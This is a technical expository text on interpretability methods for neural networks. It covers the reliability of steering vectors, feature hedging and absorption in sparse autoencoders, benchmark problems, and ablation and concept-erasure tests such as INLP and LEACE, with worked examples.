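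- balance the labels among the successes and the failures
- remove from the vector the directions that produce the label words
- swap the labels in the training examples

Balancing would be difficult with this model. It requires failures that end in "contradiction", and the model produced only 2 of those in 500 entailment problems.

The paper is also inconsistent about the vector's strength. According to the text, no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments. But the reported accuracy on the original problems is 100 per cent at strengths from 0.25 to 1 and collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the other tests. The unsteered accuracy of 69.6 per cent suggests that these results cover both kinds of problem. If so, a moderate preference for "contradiction" was enough for the model to answer every problem correctly. That is possible if the unsteered model gave "entailment"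 a somewhat lower probability on the contradictions than on the entailments, though still a higher one than "contradiction". The vector would still have added only a preference for one label.

### Averages that hide reversals

Another benchmark, CLUTRR, asks about family relationships. Steering changed all 100 of Llama's answers on it from "entailment" to "contradiction", which corrected 50 and made the other 50 wrong. The change therefore didn't show up in Llama's accuracy, which was 50 per cent both with and without the vector.

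Averages can also hide reversals when steering seems to work. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's character. One set tests impatience, for example by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each set, they computed a mean difference from 250 questions with the answers filled in, and added it while the model answered 500 new ones. They measured the change in

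m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's score for an answer before it turns scores into probabilities. On average, m rose. But on about a third of the questions it fell, so steering had made the behaviour less likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the 36 sets, and 50 per cent is about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

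The average of m rises by 1 if m rises by 1 on every question, but also if it rises by 2 on two thirds of the questions and falls by 1 on the rest. Someone using a vector to make a model safer would want to know which happened. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case in which the average over questions about gun rights rose smoothly with steering strength while m fell on many individual questions. The post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. It also warns that testing one explanation after another for the variance would amount to p-hacking, which means searching until something looks significant by chance.

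Tan, Chanin and colleagues had reported these reversals in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes a partial explanation from their work: models favour particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training data are balanced. This could cause reversals. Suppose steering raises m by 1 on every question but also favours "A" by 2. Then m rises by 3 when "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour and falls by 1 when "B" is. If the two cases are equally common, the average change is 1, which correctly measures the effect on the behaviour, but m falls on half the questions.

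Another explanation is the geometry of the training data. For each training question, Braun and colleagues subtracted the activation with one answer from the activation with the other. When these differences pointed in similar directions, steering with their average had a stronger effect and caused fewer reversals. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, some differences were perpendicular to the average. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the average difference. Researchers can check both properties before steering, but the evidence comes from a single model and only from multiple-choice questions.

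Braun and colleagues also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors steered about equally well, but their directions differed. For the same training questions, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because vectors trained with the same prompt type on a few hundred examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. Different ways of estimating a steering vector can therefore give very different directions that change the behaviour by a similar amount.

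### Controls for a claim about meaning

To claim that a steering vector works because of what it represents, researchers have to rule out other ways it could have changed the output.

The usual control is a random vector of the same length. A steering vector can easily have a larger effect than this control, because a random vector barely overlaps with anything the later layers respond to. *The Confidence Manifold* used two controls for a direction that steers models towards correct answers: a random vector, and the same random vector with its component along that direction removed. In thousands of dimensions, these two controls are almost the same vector.

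A random vector with the same side effect is a stricter control, because it disturbs the model as much as the real one does. Sadeghi and Becker used this control when they steered three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 trivia questions. The steering vector was a model's average activation on questions it could not answer minus its average on questions it could, judged by six attempts at each question. An error counts as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and as confident if it did so in at least four. In both cases, no attempt gave the correct answer.

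| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors: rise in "I don't know", steering vector | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Uncertain errors: rise in "I don't know", random vector | 7 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| Confident errors: rise in "I don't know", steering vector | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Errors with a correct answer in another attempt: corrected by steering vector | 11% | 3% | 3% |
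| Errors with a correct answer in another attempt: corrected by random vector | 6% | 6% | 9% |

The vector made the models express ignorance far more often than random vectors did. It did not reliably help them answer correctly, since random vectors corrected about as many errors. Without this control, LLaMA's 11 per cent might have looked like evidence that steering improved factual recall. Random vectors also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, so that contrast alone doesn't show that the vector represents uncertainty.

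Even a vector that passes this test may be mislabelled. The model had already declined to answer between 68 and 92 per cent of the questions labelled "unknown", so the vector may represent the tendency to say "I don't know" rather than a lack of knowledge. A vector built only from wrong answers would help separate the two, but Sadeghi and Becker did not try one.

Tests of a steering vector's effect on other behaviours have to include some tasks with the same possible answers as the target task. Trivia questions would not have revealed the fault in Yuan and Vlachos's vector, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer to them. The entailment problems revealed it because they use the same two labels as the target task and the model could already solve them.

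Reversing the labels can also show whether a vector just promotes one label. If "B" stands for taking 10 dollars now in the question about money, swapping the options makes "A" stand for it. A vector for impatience should then make "A" more likely, while a vector for the letter "B" will still make "B" more likely. In the training examples, too, each letter should stand for the behaviour equally often.

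Reversing the vector is another useful check. If adding a small amount of it makes the model say "I don't know" more often, subtracting the same amount should make the model say it less often. If both make it more frequent, the cause is probably the disturbance and not the direction. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Qwen's "unknown" vector to Gemma, it pointed partly away from Gemma's own (cosine −0.36), yet it raised "I don't know" on uncertain errors by 7 points, compared with 1 point for a random vector. They did not test the reversed vector, which could have helped explain the increase.

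Shuffling outcomes is a less reliable control than it appears. Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned which examples counted as successes and failures, and the vector computed from the shuffled groups also turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". They attribute this to the correlation between an example's label ("entailment" or "contradiction") and its outcome, but shuffling should remove that correlation. A likelier reason is that the averages of two random groups always differ a little, mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. Here the main such direction was probably the one separating the two labels. Yuan and Vlachos rescale their vectors to a fixed length, which would have made this small chance difference as strong as the real one. Its sign would be random, so about half of many repeated shuffles should give vectors that push towards "entailment".

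None of these controls shows that the network normally uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing part of an activation can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that is otherwise dormant.

### Useful control without a pure direction

Many people steer a model to change its behaviour, and they don't need to know what the vector represents to do that. An instruction in a prompt also changes many things inside a model at once, and people use prompts anyway. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism they don't fully understand, provided that trials have measured the benefits and side effects. Judged by its benefits and side effects, the "unknown" vector did fairly well. It made the three models say "I don't know" to 7, 3 and 1 per cent of the questions that they would otherwise have answered correctly. Whether fewer wrong answers justify losing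 those correct ones depends on the application.

The benchmark AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods by this practical standard. Each method must make a model include a given concept in its answers. Another model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how strongly the concept appears, how well the answer follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered better than any method that changes activations, and that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders.

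Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found the same advantage for prompting in all three models they tested. On Gemma-2-9B, the average score was 0.17 without steering, 0.48 with the mean difference, 0.84 with their own method and 1.03 with a short instruction in the prompt. Their method takes the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, and keeps only the part along directions in which that concept's examples vary more than other concepts' examples do.

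However, Xenos and colleagues showed that impurity can also make control worse. They built vectors for ten AxBench concepts, first from examples on a natural mix of topics and then from sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, the unfiltered vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and their score fell by 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic's direction raised the score to 0.583. Their own method scored 0.543 without topic labels, but it can only detect a companion property that also varies among the other concepts. If a property occurs only with the target concept, the method will treat it as part of that concept.

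Most impurities will do less harm than this one, because the skew in this experiment was extreme and AxBench penalises answers that drift off the subject. The harm also depends on the problems the vector is used on. A preference for the word "contradiction" ruins the answers when most of the problems are not contradictions, but is harmless when all of them are.

One way to limit such damage is to steer only when a probe detects the need for it. In LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown" only on questions that a probe had flagged. This reduced the share of correct answers lost from 7 to 2 per cent and kept 65 per cent of the gain on uncertain errors. In Gemma it made almost no difference, because steering had lost few correct answers in the first place. The vector stays as impure as before, so limiting the damage depends on the detector. Yuan and Vlachos's vector seemed free of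 side effects only because they used information about which problems were of the kind that the model had failed, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

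## What the features of a sparse autoencoder correspond to

A probe or steering vector picks up whatever correlates with its labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, so it avoids errors from badly chosen labeled examples, such as a poor set of harmful requests. However, features that often occur together in the training text can still distort its directions. This is a more serious problem than correlated predictors in a regression, because it can change what a latent represents.

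### Predictors learned together with their weights

Minimizing the training loss of a sparse autoencoder, ‖h − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣᵢ|zᵢ|, involves two regressions, each of which estimates the other's predictors. If the strengths zᵢ are fixed, the best directions dᵢ (the decoder) come from regressing the activations h on the strengths. If the directions are fixed, the best strengths for one activation come from a lasso with non-negative weights that uses the directions as predictors. The encoder approximates the solution to this lasso.

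When a regression predicts the price of flats from floor area and number of rooms, correlation between the two makes their coefficients hard to tell apart but doesn't change what each predictor measures. A sparse autoencoder learns its own predictors, so correlation can produce a latent for a mixture of two features, or a latent with exceptions that nobody would guess from its name. More data won't correct this if the mixture has a lower loss than the true features.

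Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly than the penalty does. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of activations, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

### One latent for two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied dictionaries that have fewer latents than the network has features. Their simplest case has two features and one latent. Suppose mentioning a weapon moves the activation by (1, 0) and mentioning a gun moves it by a further (0, 1). A gun is a weapon, so the gun feature never occurs without the weapon feature. In this example, 10 per cent of requests mention a gun, 30 per cent mention only another weapon, and the rest have an activation of zero.

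The paper plots the loss for these probabilities but doesn't give the exact minimum, which takes only a few lines to calculate. Let the encoder and decoder share one vector l of length one ("tied weights"), with no constant term and no sparsity penalty. The reconstruction is then (l·h)l, and its squared error is ‖h‖² − (l·h)². Minimising the average error means maximising lᵀMl, where M is the average of hhᵀ:

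M = 0.3·(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + 0.1·(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ = [0.4, 0.1; 0.1, 0.1]

The best l is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which is about (0.96, 0.29).

| Request | Share | Activation | Error with (1, 0) | Error with (0.96, 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon | 60% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Weapon, not a gun | 30% | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Gun | 10% | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | 0.07 |

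A latent that pointed only in the weapons direction would reconstruct three quarters of the weapon requests perfectly, but tilting it 17 degrees towards the guns direction lowers the average error by 30 per cent. If three quarters of the weapon requests were about guns, the best latent would be about (0.76, 0.65), an almost even mixture of the weapons and guns directions.

The omitted-variable formula gives nearly the same answer. If the latent's strength were 1 for every weapon request and 0 for all others, the best direction would be the slope from regressing the activations on that strength. That slope is (1, 0.25), because a quarter of weapon requests mention a gun. Tied weights tilt the direction slightly further towards guns, because a direction tilted that way also gives gun requests a greater strength.

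Chanin and colleagues call this mixing *feature hedging*. They trained a one-latent autoencoder on a similar pair, in which the specific feature accompanied the general one a fifth of the time. The latent's cosine with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one, and the eigenvector calculation gives 0.24. They also tried features that could each occur alone:

- **Independent features.** The latent was pure. The decoder's constant term absorbed the other feature at its average strength.
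- **Positive correlation.** The latent mixed in some of the other feature when the sparsity penalty was low. A high penalty prevented this, because the mixture made the latent active more often.
- **Negative correlation.** The latent contained a negative amount of the other feature. Raising the penalty didn't help, since subtracting a feature doesn't make a latent active more often.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested indirectly for hedging, in which a latent contains parts of features that lack their own latents. They trained an autoencoder, then continued training two copies, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old directions should change more along the new ones than along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, they tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536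 latents. Measured hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, but it was above zero at every width. When they added a single latent in one case, it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most along the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

The measure does not account for the sign of each change. It shows that what a latent represents depends on the number of other latents, as expected from hedging, but it does not show that the old latents ended up closer to features of the network.

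A sparse autoencoder can mix correlated features when too few of its latents are active at once, just as it can when it has too few latents in total. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model in which two of five features were active on average, and limited the autoencoder to an average of 1.8 active latents. The latents for four of the features then mixed in the fifth, positively or negatively depending on the sign of its correlation with them. When the correlation was zero, they did not mix it in.

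### A latent that misses guns

With a second latent, the dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly using the directions (1, 0) for weapons and (0, 1) for guns, but a gun request then needs both latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The sparser solution therefore has one latent for guns that includes the weapon direction, and another that is active for every weapon except guns. The second would look like a weapons latent in any list of examples that activate it, but an alarm based on it would miss every gun request.

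Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. In a toy model with four independent features, their autoencoder recovered all four. When they made a specific feature occur only with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B when they studied the first letters of words. One latent in an early layer seemed to stand for "starts with S", but on the word "short" it was inactive and a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with a probe for the letter S, but it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability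 to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, zeroing it no longer had much effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Their count is probably too low because it includes a word only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect.

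| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What causes it | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| When it occurs | Correlated features share too few latents | A specific feature occurs only with a general one |
| What goes wrong | The latent's direction mixes features | The general latent misses some cases |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by summing the losses of several nested dictionaries. For example, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 512. A general latent in the smallest dictionary therefore can't rely on a specific latent outside it to cover the cases where it doesn't fire. But smaller dictionaries hedge more, and hedging adds specific features to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them. *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two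 errors by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight. In a toy model with three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three. In Gemma-2-2B, intermediate weights improved several benchmark scores, but two tests that should measure the same thing gave different best weights.

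### Tests with known features

Researchers can check directly whether a dictionary is right if they construct the activations from features they chose themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The features occurred independently, and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time. Neither hedging nor absorption should occur under these conditions.

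When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. Missing a feature that occurs three times in a million activations adds almost nothing to the loss.

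These percentages probably don't carry over to language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 80 to 320 active latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that are mostly wrong.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) included correlations and hierarchies among 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents. It measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature by the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest, at about 0.88, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Logistic regression, which had the advantage of labels, scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This shows that the features were nearly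 all linearly readable and that the autoencoders failed to isolate them. With stronger correlations, the autoencoders explained more of the variance but detected features slightly less well, as one would expect if they used the correlations to combine features.

The scores look much better than Korznikov and colleagues' 7 to 9 per cent partly because they are averages over latents, which can be high even if most of the 16,384 features have no latent of their own.

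Even a perfectly matching direction doesn't guarantee that a latent detects the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small toy network that represented 22 features. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features had a latent whose direction matched closely but which was never active when the feature was present. In a deliberately worse autoencoder, 17 did. One reason is that the network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the matching test ignores signs. The test can therefore match one latent to both features, although the latent can be active for only one of them.

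### Random directions and unreliable benchmarks

With real activations, researchers must use indirect tests, and a test is useful only if a bad dictionary fails it. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted, much as others compare probes on trained and untrained networks. They fixed the directions at random values in some and fixed the encoder in others. In a third group, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

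On Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Another model can predict when a latent is active from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single latent can classify a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing latents edits one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Requiring a direction to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point still leaves plenty of room for learning. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other. Autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed did much worse on two tests, which shows that those tests detect learning. They explained 58 per cent of the variance, and they scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, where trained ones scored 0.72 to 0.74.

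Classifying a concept with a single latent is a weaker test, because a dictionary of more than 70,000 latents will contain some that match a given concept by chance. With 225 latents active, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, and advised against using two of them. Both measure whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained. A perfect dictionary of made-up features scored lower on one of them than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The conflicting results about the best weights for Matryoshka autoencoders came from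 these two tests, so neither result is good evidence for or against that proposal.

Even the most reliable test in the audit, which involved training probes on latents for 113 datasets, was poor at ranking similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs from three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the designs with confidence. On nine of the others, a different design scored best with each seed. A small improvement reported from a single training run may therefore be due only to the random seed.

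### Dictionaries from different seeds

If a dictionary listed the network's own features, retraining it from a different random seed should produce the same list. Chanin cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose's finding that only about 30 per cent of features recur between seeds.

The share of features that are stable across seeds depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 latents active at a time, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted which features were stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, so they can help identify unstable features without training several dictionaries.

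When several characteristics are correlated, chance differences between samples determine which ones a lasso keeps. The random seed could similarly affect which latents a sparse autoencoder learns. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle. Several latents spread around the circle can reconstruct any time fairly well, and they would do so equally well if all were rotated by the same angle. Two seeds could then produce latents for different hours, even though both sets describe the same circle.

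Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation. Across several models and types of autoencoder, the individual unstable latents varied from seed to seed, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred. In synthetic data, autoencoders could recover such a group of features as a whole without recovering the individual features. The stable latents accounted for most of the autoencoders' success in reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. A latent that appears in only one dictionary may therefore reflect real structure in the network, but it would be a mistake to count it as a separate feature.

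Part of the instability comes from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on smaller samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of latents trained on 5 million activations closely matched a latent in the 500-million dictionary, and 29 per cent of those trained on 50 million did. Reconstruction was already nearly as good with 5 million activations as with 500 million. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began with the same random weights. Dictionaries from different seeds might agree less.

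### Latents as inputs to a probe

A latent can be useful without corresponding exactly to a feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are better inputs for a probe than raw activations. An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they can't add information. But if latents resemble concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might need fewer examples or be less affected by wrong labels.

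They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they selected up to 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a penalised logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with standard methods applied to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. To avoid choosing the best method using the test results, they chose it on validation data, then measured whether including the latent probes among the options improved test performance.

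Sparse autoencoder latents didn't improve probing on average, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on the activations did better than probes on the latents when some labels were wrong and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 in French translations of the same texts.

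An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for probes that used latents, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how an unequal comparison can produce such a result. Probes that used latents from only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The share rose to 19.6 per cent when the probes used each latent's highest activation over the whole text, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines could also combine information from all tokens, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

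Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had also reported that latents outperform activations on safety-related tasks, but they used latents from many tokens and activations from only the last one. A later survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), argues that their study and that of Kantamneni and colleagues need not contradict each other. The two studies also differ in which latents they used, how they trained the classifier and what they compared it with, and the survey warns against attributing the disagreement solely to how tokens were combined.

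In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, logistic regression beat the latents even though every feature was a direction by construction. The autoencoders themselves must therefore cause at least part of the gap, and it can't all be due to features that language models don't represent as directions.

### Wider dictionaries and useful hypotheses

An autoencoder can find the right features even when they are correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, the toy autoencoder recovered its two features perfectly when it had two latents, whether the features were positively or negatively correlated. One could reasonably hope that wide enough dictionaries will do the same for language models.

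Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and even extremely wide dictionaries seem to miss some. Widening the dictionary also doesn't help when one feature occurs only with another, because wider dictionaries have more absorption. Three of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested failed even when they had as many latents as features and the features were uncorrelated. TopK recovered equally common features almost perfectly, which suggests that better training methods could help, but it recovered fewer than half when the frequencies varied.

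A more modest defence is that latents can suggest hypotheses even if they aren't the network's own units. A probe can find only a property that someone has labelled, while a dictionary offers thousands of candidates that nobody had to specify in advance. Researchers also have tools for looking up the texts on which each latent is active. Those texts show when a latent is right, but not which cases it misses. To discover that a latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short", researchers have to collect S words independently and check each one.

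Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of useful hypotheses, both about datasets. In one, a latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset labelled "grammatical". Three language models then judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. Training without labels may have helped, since the latent couldn't learn their errors. But any classifier that agrees less often with the original labels has an advantage on these sentences, and the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences.

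The other example comes from a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A single latent distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers counted the last token of each text and found that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while human ones more often ended in a space. Logistic regression could have revealed this too, because it was also most active on punctuation when they ran it on other text. The researchers could confirm the shortcut by counting tokens, without deciding whether the latent was a real feature of the network.

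## Testing whether the network uses a direction

A latent or a probe can describe the activations correctly even if what it describes doesn't affect the network's answers. In the two-property model, the network encodes harm if the direction a is not zero, but uses it only if u·a is not zero, where u is the weight vector of the later layers. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change the training data, some of the network's units, or the activations.

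### Properties that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They then tested whether a probe could distinguish past from present tense in the network's activations on other sentences.

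The probe identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time in one recurrent network trained without variation in tense, and 82.9 per cent of the time in the same kind of network trained on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similarly close. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63 per cent, but varying tense in training still made little difference.

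These networks did not need tense for their task, but their answers may still depend on it, because training only on the past tense does not teach a network to give the same answer when the tense changes. A second experiment avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although relying on it would have made the network less accurate. The "c" was harder to detect in smaller networks.

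### Removing units

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested groups of units in four image classifiers. For a class such as "bookcase", they divided each layer's units into 16 groups of equal size, based on selectivity (how much more strongly a unit responds to that class than to others) and average activation. They trained a probe for the class on each group. Separately, they set each group's outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

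The best probes came from units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to others, but removing most of these groups did little harm. Removing the most selective and active group had the largest effect in all four networks, although other groups also mattered in two of them. In one layer of AlexNet, removing a selective and highly active group pushed "bookcase" down the ranking of classes by nearly 300 places.

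Zeroing a highly active unit moves it further from its average than zeroing a less active one, so part of the result may reflect the size of the change. Setting each unit to its average would remove its variation across inputs without shifting that average.

A small effect from removing a unit is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use what the unit responds to. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit selective for beds. Removing it hardly changed overall accuracy but made the network much worse at recognizing classes related to beds. A network may also spread a property over many units. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguished function words from content words had almost no effect on a language model's predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends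 removing directions instead, because that removes the property from all the units at once.

### Removing a property with successive probes

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed directions from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. They reasoned that if removing a property makes the predictions worse, BERT uses that property. To remove it, they used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

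1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the probe's weight vector w out of every activation, so that h becomes h − (w·h)w/‖w‖².
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

With more than two classes, a probe has several weight vectors, and each round removes all of them. The control was to remove the same number of random directions. The table gives the results when the word to be predicted was visible in the text. Before any removal, BERT got about 94 per cent of these words right.

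| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

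A probe could find the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which scores 59 per cent, yet removing this information did no harm. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

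The large effects are harder to interpret than the small ones. Removing grammatical relations took away 96 per cent of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. As a control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the removed labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 93 and 97 per cent for the two sets of part-of-speech tags, but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

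### Removing the filter or the pattern

INLP needs so many rounds because it removes filters. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. The proof that it can't when the averages are equal is short. A linear probe's average score over a class is its score at the class's average activation. With a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing all the scores in a class by their average never raises the average loss. If the classes have the same average activation, every example then gets the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

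To remove all linear information about a property with two values, one therefore has to remove the whole mean difference Δ. Projecting out a probe's weights w leaves a mean difference of

Δ − (w·Δ)w/‖w‖²

which is zero only if w points along Δ. In the two-channel brain recordings, Δ is (3, 0) and the best weights are (1, 2). Projecting out Δ removes the signal in one step and leaves channel 2 intact. INLP needs two rounds, which leave nothing at all because the recordings have only two entries.

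LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, also removes Δ, but it changes the activations as little as possible:

1. Subtract the average activation and whiten the data, so that they vary equally in all directions.
2. Project out the mean difference in these coordinates.
3. Return to the original coordinates and add the average back.

For two classes, the three steps reduce to

h′ = h − [w·(h − h̄) / (w·Δ)]·Δ

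where h̄ is the average activation and w is the discriminant. LEACE thus measures the property with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. In the example, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (−2x₂, x₂), which preserves the noise in channel 1 that channel 2 can predict. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for projecting out Δ.

The choice of method affected the conclusions about BERT. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a probe could still partly read the tags. With LEACE, the effect on word prediction was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6, but Belrose and colleagues point out that it is hard to attribute that effect to part of speech when so many other dimensions are missing.

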